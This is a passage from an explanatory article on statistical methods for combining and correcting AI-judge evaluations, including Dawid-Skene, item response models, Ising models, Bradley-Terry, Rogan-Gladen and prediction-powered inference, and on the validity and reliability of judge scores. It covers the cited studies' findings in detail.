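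The algorithm has had mixed results with AI judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining ratings from 11 to 20 small open models on public datasets that have human labels. On toxic comments, Dawid-Skene was right 73.5 per cent of the time and simple averaging 69.0 per cent. But when the judges had to decide which of two responses was safer, Dawid-Skene was right only 54.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while averaging reached 71.7 per cent. In Kohli's panel, Dawid-Skene closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent judges.

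Some researchers use a few gold labels to guide the algorithm. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from only two AI classifiers. The rate at which two classifiers agree isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is, so the study used 400 human labels to set the initial confusion matrices. It also built in a preference for solutions in which both classifiers are usually right.

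### Weights for rating scales

When judges rate on a scale from 1 to 5, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, and with only a few hundred responses, many of them are nearly empty. The matrix also treats the ratings as unordered categories.

The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, needs only five numbers per judge on such a scale. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that educational testers use to estimate ability and question difficulty together. When it is applied to judges, each response has an unknown quality θ, and the probability that a judge rates it k or higher is

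P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β_k))

The thresholds β_k describe how the judge uses the scale. A harsh judge has high thresholds, so a response needs higher quality to earn the same rating. The discrimination α describes how strongly the judge's ratings depend on quality. If the threshold for a rating is 0, a judge with α = 3 has a 5 per cent chance of giving that rating or higher to a response of quality −1, and a 95 per cent chance for a response of quality +1. For a judge with α = 0.3, the chances are 43 and 57 per cent, so the rating is very little help in estimating quality.

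*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses this model to combine AI judges. It estimates the judges' parameters and the quality of every response together, without gold labels. It gives each judge a weight roughly proportional to α², so the first judge in the example would count about a hundred times as much as the second. A statistical penalty shrinks α towards zero for judges whose ratings seem unrelated to quality.

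Ahn tested the method on summaries, chatbot replies and translations. The main panel combined Claude Sonnet 4.6 with four mostly weaker open models. The table shows the rank correlation between each combined score and human ratings. The last row shows the correlation for Claude alone.

| Method | Summaries (1,600) | Replies (360) | Translations (19,725) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.416 |
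| Median | 0.523 | 0.643 | 0.406 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.538 | 0.674 | 0.418 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.695 | 0.423 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.426 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.531 | 0.700 | 0.417 |

The mean of five judges did no better than Claude alone on any dataset, and in the earlier example the simple majority did worse than the best judge. AGORA did slightly better than Claude. AGORA's advantage over Dawid-Skene was negligible on the full set of summaries but grew to 0.021 when Ahn used only 50 summaries at a time. With 50 summaries, 86 per cent of the confusion-matrix cells had fewer than five observations.

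The gains over the mean, 0.010 to 0.035, probably overstate what a typical panel would gain, because Ahn deliberately chose a panel of unequal judges. Across 30 panels drawn at random from 14 models and tested on 50 items at a time, AGORA's gains averaged 0.008 for summaries, 0.003 for replies and zero for translations.

Ahn also proposes a measure, agreement dispersion, to tell in advance whether weighting will help. The evaluator averages each judge's correlations with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. If four judges have averages of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the dispersion is 0.17/0.5, or about 0.35. If all four averages are equal, the dispersion is zero, and there is little reason to prefer one judge to another.

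Across 60 more random panels, the dispersion correlated with AGORA's gain over the mean at 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on replies. Only 6 of these panels were as uneven as the main one on summaries, and 15 on replies. Weighting matters most when a panel contains very poor judges. As Ahn added up to eight judges that rated at random, the mean's correlation on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed above 0.54.

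The dispersion shows that a judge disagrees with the others, but not who is right. Like Dawid-Skene, the graded response model assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true quality. If four of five judges reward a confident tone and the fifth does not, the model may estimate confidence instead of quality and give the fifth judge the lowest weight.

### Separating quality from shared error

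CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, allows for hidden influences on the scores besides quality. These confounders, such as the length or style of a response, sway several judges at once.

CARE starts from how each pair of judges' scores is related after accounting for all the other judges. It splits these relationships into direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model, and a few hidden factors that each affect many judges. The next step is to identify which factor is quality. By default, CARE uses the strongest, on the assumption that judges respond more to quality than to anything else they have in common. If this may be wrong, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings, or choosing the factor that affects all the judges most evenly.

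The proof for numerical scores also requires that quality and the confounders affect the judges in clearly different patterns. Length would meet this condition if some judges rewarded it and others penalised it. If every judge rewarded length to the same degree, quality and length would merge into a single factor, and CARE would count long responses as good ones. CARE therefore cannot correct the panel described earlier, in which every judge makes the same errors on the same responses.

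On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE's scores were closer to the human ratings than those from the mean or any other method tested. Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced the error of simple averaging by 17.4 per cent on average. That figure comes from adding up errors measured on different scales, so it mostly reflects one dataset with errors of around 30 points. The improvements on individual datasets range from 5 to 33 per cent and average 15 per cent.

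CARE has two versions. On six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences, the version designed for such data beat the average every time, by 1 to 13 percentage points. The version designed for numerical scores did worse than the average on three of the six. In Ahn's tests, which used other judges and datasets, CARE's correlations were 0.544, 0.688 and 0.418, slightly higher than the mean's but lower than AGORA's.

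CARE also reduced some errors that many judges shared. Zhao and colleagues gave the judges worthless answers, such as the phrase "Thought process:" alone. The majority accepted that phrase as correct 67 per cent of the time, while CARE never did. For the single word "Solution", CARE lowered the acceptance rate only from 56 to 37 per cent.

Balasubramanian and colleagues model the links between judges more directly, with Ising models, which come from the physics of magnets. In an Ising model, each judge has its own tendency to flag, and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to flag together than their separate tendencies would imply. The log-odds of harm are then

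b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

where Jⱼ is 1 if judge j flags the response and 0 if it does not, and the last sum runs over pairs of judges. In the simpler version of the model, the couplings are the same for harmful and harmless responses. The last sum then disappears, which leaves a weighted vote whose weights allow for judges that duplicate each other. In the fuller version, the couplings differ, so agreement between judges is itself evidence.

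When judges' votes are correlated, a nearly unanimous "harmless" verdict can be evidence of harm. Suppose judges tend to nearly all flag or nearly all pass a harmful response, but always split about 30 to 70 on a harmless one. Near-unanimity in either direction then suggests that the response is harmful. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in a situation like this, a rule that assumes independence keeps making errors however many judges are added, even if each is better than chance, while a rule that accounts for the dependence between judges becomes almost always right.

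They tested both versions with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Is a summary correct? | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

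These gains are large, but the methods needed between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items to estimate their parameters. They also need a fairly large panel. With three judges, the fuller model has 13 unknown parameters, but the eight possible vote patterns give only seven independent frequencies from which to estimate them. By this count, the model needs at least five judges. The gains are measured against voting, so they don't show whether the best of the six judges would have done as well alone.

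Both approaches still rely on assumptions about how the hidden label explains the votes. CARE assumes that quality is the strongest common influence, and the Ising model assumes that couplings between pairs of graders describe all the remaining dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with a model that assumes independence, adding couplings only if correlations remain, and checking the result against a small labelled set.

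### Combining pairwise verdicts

When judges compare two responses at a time, the simplest summary is each model's win rate. But win rates are misleading if models face different opponents, since winning 60 per cent against strong models may be more impressive than winning 70 per cent against weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, corrects for this by giving each model a strength s:

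P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A model with a lead of 1 in strength has a 73 per cent chance, and one with a lead of 2 has an 88 per cent chance. The analyst chooses the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Because all the strengths lie on one scale, the statistical model can predict the result between two models that were never compared directly. It can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so it treats such results as noise.

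The standard model treats all judges alike. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, add a number dₖ for each judge k and divide the lead by it:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−((sᵢ − sⱼ)/dₖ))

A judge with a large d is close to 50–50 even when one response is much better, so its preferences affect the ranking less. The method estimates d along with the strengths, without gold labels. It uses the probability a judge assigns to each answer, averaged over both orders of the two responses, so it works only with models whose probabilities are available.

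Qian and colleagues used eight small open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, as judges to rank 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. Ranking the summaries by average win probability gave a rank correlation of 0.452 with human ratings. Fitting the standard Bradley-Terry model to the same probabilities accounted for most of the improvement, raising the correlation to 0.494, and allowing for differences between judges raised it to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 with the standard Bradley-Terry model, so adding the other seven judges and estimating each judge's reliability improved the correlation by only 0.001.

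The estimates of d mostly reflect how consistent a judge is with itself. Judges whose preferences formed fewer cycles received more weight, and on the summaries the correlation between consistency and weight was 0.90. The more consistent judges also tended to agree better with people. But a judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, so the method could give it a high weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share such a bias, it may persist in the combined ranking.

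## Can a small set of human labels correct a biased judge?

Yes, but the correction can require many labels, and when harm is rare, the corrected score may be little better than one based on the human labels alone. An evaluator has people label some of the responses that the judge has rated, measures the judge's errors on those responses, and uses them to adjust the judge's score for the rest. This assumes that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful where people can reasonably hold different standards.

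### Why more ratings leave the bias in place

Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of bad responses and 5 per cent of good ones. Its sensitivity, the share of bad responses it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of good responses it passes, is 0.95.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are bad, and the judge flags 90 of the bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. It therefore flags about 5.9 per cent of responses (585 in 10,000) when only 1 per cent are bad, and about 85 per cent of its flags are false.

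Rating more responses makes this figure more precise but no more accurate. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 4.4 to 7.3 per cent with 1,000 responses, and from 5.7 to 6.0 per cent with 100,000. Neither interval contains the correct rate, and the narrower one is more misleading.

The direction of the bias depends on how common bad responses are. This judge gives the right rate only when a third of the responses are bad, because its misses and false flags then cancel out. It therefore makes a safe model look worse than it is and a dangerous model look slightly better. If half the responses are bad, for example, it gives a rate of 47.5 per cent.

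The judge in this example agrees with the correct labels on 95 per cent of responses, so a high agreement rate does not rule out a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 85 per cent agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, such a judge could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differ by almost 30 points.

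### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the correct share of bad responses and p the share that the judge flags. The flags come partly from bad responses and partly from good ones:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

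Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85, or 0.01, which is the correct rate.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-flag rate, the share of good responses that the judge wrongly flags. If the evaluator estimates this share at 4 per cent when it is really 5, the correction gives 0.0185/0.86, or about 2.2 per cent, more than twice the correct rate. If the evaluator estimates it at 6 per cent, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible for a true rate. Errors of this size are hard to avoid, because with 200 labelled good responses the standard error of a 5 per cent false-flag rate is about 1.5 points.

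*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. An extended version lets those rates differ between groups of responses.

### How many labels does the correction need?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, it rests on this variance:

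[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge rates, m₀ is the number that humans labelled good, and m₁ is the number they labelled bad. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on the number of human labels. When the judge is poor, the divisor is small, which makes all three terms larger.

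In simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 test responses, these intervals contained the correct rate about 95 per cent of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers, 30 per cent of incorrect ones, and 30 per cent of all the answers in the test. They report that about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. This case is unusually favourable because false acceptances alone could explain the 30 per cent acceptance rate, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Even so, their published formula gives an interval of about 0.13 with 100 labelled correct answers and 100 labelled incorrect ones. If the judge had accepted half of the test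 answers, the corrected accuracy would be 33 per cent, and an interval of 0.1 would require almost 900 labels.

Results on real data were also imprecise. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

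An evaluator can get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by dividing them well between good and bad responses. For judges with low error rates, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √(false-flag rate / miss rate)

The judge in the first example has a flag rate of 0.0585, a false-flag rate of 0.05 and a miss rate of 0.10, so under the rule the evaluator would label about 11 good responses for every bad one. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind to estimate the rates roughly, then splitting the remaining labels according to the rule. The evaluator should not favour flagged responses when choosing which to label, because that would make the judge's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

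The evaluator could also ignore the judge and have people label a random sample of the test responses. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, 200 such labels give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Using the same 200 labels for the Rogan-Gladen correction removes the judge's bias but gives a standard error of at least 1.8 percentage points, even with unlimited ratings from the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is the more precise of the two. For a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses, and with a large set of labels, their condition implies the following:

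- A judge with an accuracy below about 85 per cent never helps.
- A judge with 90 per cent accuracy helps if the correct rate is between 17 and 83 per cent.
- At a harm rate of 1 per cent, the judge's accuracy must be above 99 per cent.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

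### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the labels is to measure how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled responses and subtract the difference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For an average, the estimate is

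judge's average on the unlabelled responses + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose the judge flags 5.85 per cent of 10,000 unlabelled responses as bad. People label another 500, chosen at random, and find 5 bad ones (1.0 per cent). The judge flags 29 of the same 500 (5.8 per cent), so its rate is 4.8 points too high. The corrected estimate of the rate of bad responses is therefore 5.85 − 4.8, or 1.05 per cent.

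The method makes no assumptions about how the judge works or why it makes mistakes, but its basic form requires the labelled and unlabelled responses to be random samples from the same population. The judge must also be independent of the labels, so an evaluator who has used the labels to improve the judge's instructions needs new labels for the correction.

The basic version can still be worse than ignoring the judge. In the example, its standard error is about 1.0 point, while the 500 human labels alone give 0.44. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge counts:

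human average on the labelled responses + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled responses − judge's average on the labelled ones)

λ = 1 gives the basic method, and λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. The method sets λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, the best λ is about 0.15, so the judge's scores have little effect on the result.

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the labelled responses as on the test, but the share of bad responses can differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts to be the same on both, and that difference usually changes with the share of bad responses.

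Suppose the evaluator's labelled set is old and 20 per cent of its responses are bad. The judge flags 22 per cent of them, so its rate appears to be only 2 points too high. Subtracting 2 points from 5.85 per cent gives 3.85 per cent, almost four times the correct rate of 1 per cent, which Rogan-Gladen still gives. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that fixed accuracy at 50 per cent in the test and varied it from 25 to 75 per cent in the labelled set.

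This advantage disappears if the judge's error rates also change. A judge may have a sensitivity of 0.95 on a labelled set of crude insults but miss half of the politely worded threats in the test. Labelling a random sample of the test responses avoids the problem for both methods, and prediction-powered inference is then usually the better choice because it is more precise.

### How many labels can a judge save?

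With a random sample of labels, the most a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They prove that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no verdicts and random sampling, however many responses the judge rates. In the running example, ρ² is only about 0.13, so the limit is 1.15. This means the judge makes 500 human labels worth at most about 575, even though it catches nine out of ten bad responses.

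Their main result concerns judges that are no more capable than the model they grade. If the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the model's own score, then ρ² cannot exceed one half. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, so an evaluator who needs 1,000 without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

For a safety score, this condition means that the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model gives bad responses. Even a very good judge can meet it if bad responses are rare, such as a judge that is wrong on 1 per cent of responses when 1 per cent of them are bad. If that judge catches every bad response but wrongly flags an equal number of good ones, half of its flags are correct, ρ² is just under 0.5, and using it is almost as good as doubling the number of human labels. The judge in the running example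 is wrong on 5 per cent of responses and reduces the number of labels needed by much less.

In tests on MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 was the judge on MT-Bench, the gain approached two for some models but never reached it. Dorner and colleagues also replaced the judge's yes-or-no verdict with the probability it assigned to each answer. This helped consistently, but the gain stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

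The limit is mathematical, so although these models are old, it applies to current ones whenever its conditions hold. Newer judges can exceed it if they make fewer mistakes than the model they grade. If a judge makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. Judges are most likely to be more accurate than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the evaluator has plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Sampling separately from different groups of responses might also help a little. But in Dorner and colleagues' tests on leading models, adding a judge still rarely more than doubled the value of human labels sampled in the same way.

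### Comparing two models

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, its bias shrinks the gap between them but keeps them in the right order. The raw gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a J of 0.85, a true gap of 2 points is measured as 1.7.

But a judge's error rates often differ between models, which can put the models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions, gets 80 per cent right, and marks other models against its own answers. Models A and B are right wherever the judge is right, but A is right on 85 per cent of all questions and B on 95 per cent. The judge marks a model wrong only when the model is right and the judge is wrong, which happens on 5 per cent of questions for A and 15 per cent for B. A therefore scores 95 per cent and B scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove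 that the judge reverses the entire ranking in this situation.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines the effects of correcting such comparisons. To save money, an evaluator might measure the judge's error rates on one model's responses and apply them to both models. The false-flag term then cancels, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Because J is positive, this shared correction cannot change which model is ahead. If the raw scores put the wrong model first, the correction makes its false lead larger.

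Fiedler tested this on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Each estimate is Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
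| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was better, but Qwen's raw score was 12.7 points higher. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The shared correction divided the raw gap by Qwen's J, which increased Qwen's false lead to 33 points. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. Results with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, were similar.

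PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead in biology, but it overestimated the lead by about 10 points. Fiedler attributes the overestimate to the judge's poor quality. An unrepresentative sample of labelled questions seems more likely, because PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor, and because the second judge's estimate was nearly the same, at +13.7.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still mislead when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the two models were almost equal. Checking J also requires labels for both models, so sharing then saves much less labelling. PPI++ cannot remove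 the need for labels from both models. Fiedler shows that adapting it to use one model's labels for another turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### Should labels calibrate every judge or select a few?

An evaluator with a panel of judges can use the labels to find the most accurate judges and drop the rest. The evaluator can also use the labels to calibrate the whole panel, which means learning to convert its votes into a probability that matches how often a verdict is correct. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), another single-author preprint, argues for keeping all the judges.

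If the evaluator knows exactly how the judges behave, an additional judge's vote can only add information. A judge that is right 30 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because the evaluator can reverse its votes. Without labels, methods that infer accuracy from agreement could easily mistake one for the other. In practice, the evaluator has to learn the judges' behaviour from a limited number of labels, so a poor judge may not be worth including.

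Li compared the two approaches on four benchmarks of paired responses, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Before calibration, selection gave more accurate verdicts. On JudgeBench, the five best judges were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent for the full panel, even though both methods gave more weight to accurate judges. On RewardBench, the figures were 95.9 and 93.6 per cent.

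After calibration, the full panel usually had a lower log loss than the best five (0.006 against 0.013 on RewardBench 2). Log loss penalises confident wrong probabilities most heavily, and a value of 0.006 means the panel typically gave the correct answer a probability above 99 per cent.

These results after calibration are too good to be credible. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4 to 100 per cent. But calibration adjusts only the panel's combined score, so it cannot identify the individual items the majority got wrong. The most likely explanation is that nearly every item had the same correct label, perhaps because the data recorded whether the judges had chosen the better response. Calibration could then reach 100 per cent by always giving that label, and the comparison would be weak evidence of which panel is better.

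The evidence for keeping weak judges is therefore much weaker than it appears from Li's figures. An evaluator can test both approaches by randomly assigning the better response to position A or B, fitting each approach on one part of the labelled data, and comparing their predictions on the rest.

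## Does a reliable score measure what it claims to?

A reliable score does not necessarily measure what it claims to. Some judges repeat their verdicts almost perfectly while favouring whichever response comes first. Human labels can correct a judge, but only towards what the labels record. If raters marked responses as harmful because of a rude tone, the correction would make the score track rudeness more accurately. To find out whether a score measures harm, an evaluator has to look at what else it correlates with and what makes it rise or fall. If the score is meant to describe a model's ordinary conduct, the evaluator also needs evidence that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

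### What makes a score valid?

Psychologists faced this problem with traits such as anxiety, which had no accepted measure to check a new test against. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking a test against a theory of the trait it was meant to measure. The theory predicts how the trait relates to things researchers can observe, and each prediction that comes true supports the claim that the test measures the trait. For a deception score, an evaluator could predict that a model trained to deceive would score higher than the original version, and that scores would fall in scenarios where the model had nothing to hide. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because either the score or the theory could be wrong.

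Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out in 1959 that some correlations should be low. They advised researchers to measure several traits, each with several methods. Scores for the same trait should correlate across methods, which is convergent evidence. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits do, which is discriminant evidence. For example, if AI judges and human experts both rate responses for honesty and politeness, the AI judges' honesty scores should correlate more strongly with the experts' honesty scores than with either group's politeness scores.

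| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judges' honesty and experts' honesty | 0.50 |
| Judges' honesty and judges' politeness | 0.85 |
| Experts' honesty and experts' politeness | 0.30 |

The judges' honesty scores are much closer to their own politeness scores than to the experts' honesty ratings, although the experts' ratings suggest that the two qualities are only loosely related. The judges are probably responding to something more general, such as how pleasant a response is to read. An evaluator who saw only the 0.50 might miss this and conclude that the judges measure honesty fairly well.

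Samuel Messick combined the different kinds of evidence into a unified view of validity, which he set out most fully in 1989. He held that validity is a matter of degree and belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores. One of the two main threats he described is that a score can leave out part of the construct, as a harm score does if none of the prompts concern self-harm. The other is that a score can be affected by something outside the construct, such as the length of a response. Messick also thought a case for validity should consider the consequences of using the scores.

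Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected in 2004 that this view confuses whether a test is valid with how to find out. In their account, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, so correlation is not enough. A judge that rated only length would agree fairly well with experts if good responses were usually longer, but quality would not cause its scores. The requirement that the attribute exist is also hard to meet for a dimension as broad as Petri's "misaligned behavior", because deception and self-preservation may have no common cause in the model.

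The causal account suggests testing a score by changing one feature of a response and seeing whether the score changes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on AI judges that screen text for safety. Adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could lead a judge to classify the prompt as harmless. The apology did not make the request safer, so the verdict depended partly on something other than harm.

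### Cronbach's alpha and KR-20

Experiments like that take work, and evaluators often look for evidence in the scores they already have. One common choice is internal consistency, which is how closely the items of a test, or the lines of a checklist, go together. Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's, measures it as follows:

alpha = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

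K is the number of items. If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If responses that score well on one item tend to score well on the others, the totals spread out more and alpha rises towards 1. The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, is the same formula for yes-or-no items. Each item's variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" verdicts.

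When the items have equal variances, Cronbach's alpha is the Spearman-Brown formula applied to the average correlation between items, so it grows with the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.1, alpha is 0.53 for 10 items and 0.82 for 40.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing. Suppose a checklist has ten items about politeness and ten about factual accuracy. Items within each group correlate at 0.5, and items from different groups don't correlate. The average correlation is 0.24, which gives an alpha of 0.86. Most researchers would call that good, although the total score combines two unrelated qualities.

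A low reliability value can also be acceptable. For example, a checklist for chatbot replies to suicidal users might require giving a hotline number and avoiding descriptions of methods. Both requirements matter, even if meeting one does not predict meeting the other.

### Does a low coefficient mean a poor judge?

When an AI judge fills in the checklist, KR-20 can be mistaken for the judge's reliability. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this interpretation on answers for which the correct verdicts were certain. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each containing some of ten prepared statements, chosen at random. Zhu replaced some of the missing statements with similar-looking sentences that had a different meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which of the ten statements each answer contained. On the 180 answers for which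 its output was readable, 4.7 per cent of its verdicts were wrong. In nearly all of these errors, it accepted a statement that was absent.

KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. A perfect judge would have got almost the same value, so the low coefficient is not evidence of a poor judge. It is low because Zhu selected the statements at random, so the presence of one barely predicts the presence of another.

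The near-exact match is partly luck. The judge's errors were concentrated in certain answers, which made the verdicts on those answers more alike and raised KR-20. If the errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two values runs from −0.07 to +0.07.

Zhu also simulated new sets of answers while holding the judge's error rate at 4.72 per cent. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each statement, and 0.68 when that chance varied between answers from 10 to 90 per cent. Differences between the answers alone could therefore make the same judge look useless or fairly reliable. They could also hide a real difference between judges. A judge with a 20 per cent error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457 on the most varied answers, and a judge with a 10 per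 cent error rate had 0.451 on slightly less varied ones.

Livingston-Lewis accuracy, another statistic that requires no gold labels, has a similar problem. Test developers use it to estimate how often pass-or-fail decisions are right. On the correct verdicts, it was between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the pass mark, even though every decision was right by construction. The statistic treats the checklist's ten statements as a sample from a longer list, so it counts chance differences in which statements were included as error. This suits an exam board that could have set other questions, but it does not measure the judge's mistakes.

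Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on gold verdicts as well, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects each checklist line. In this study, five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. The error rate is uncertain, and would be 18.3 per cent if every unreadable verdict counted as wrong.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, interpret reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve ...". They fitted the graded response model to ratings from seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge rated every response under four versions of the prompt: the original, and one each with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They defined reliability as the variance of the responses'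 estimated quality, divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty of the estimates.

All seven judges fell below it when they rated whether replies in a conversation were understandable, with reliabilities from 0.34 to 0.53. Surely some of these models can recognise an understandable sentence, so the low reliabilities may come from the replies and the rating scale. If nearly all the replies were understandable, the judges had almost no differences to detect, and the yes-or-no scale gave them little room to express any. Zhu objects more generally that this reliability, like an ICC, depends on how much the rated responses vary.

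Choi and colleagues' own experiments support the objection. GPT-4o's reliability in rating how natural the replies were rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale. Across three criteria, the seven judges' reliabilities ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on the three-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 on the five-point scale. Adding two points to the scale would not fix a fundamental lack of capability. In their conference slides, Choi and colleagues call reliability "an engineering choice", which fits these results better.

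Comparing judges on the same material is more informative, because the variation between responses is then the same for every judge. When judges rated the factual consistency of summaries, reliability ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o. This does not show that GPT-4o was more accurate, because a judge that makes the same mistake under all four versions of the prompt will also look reliable.

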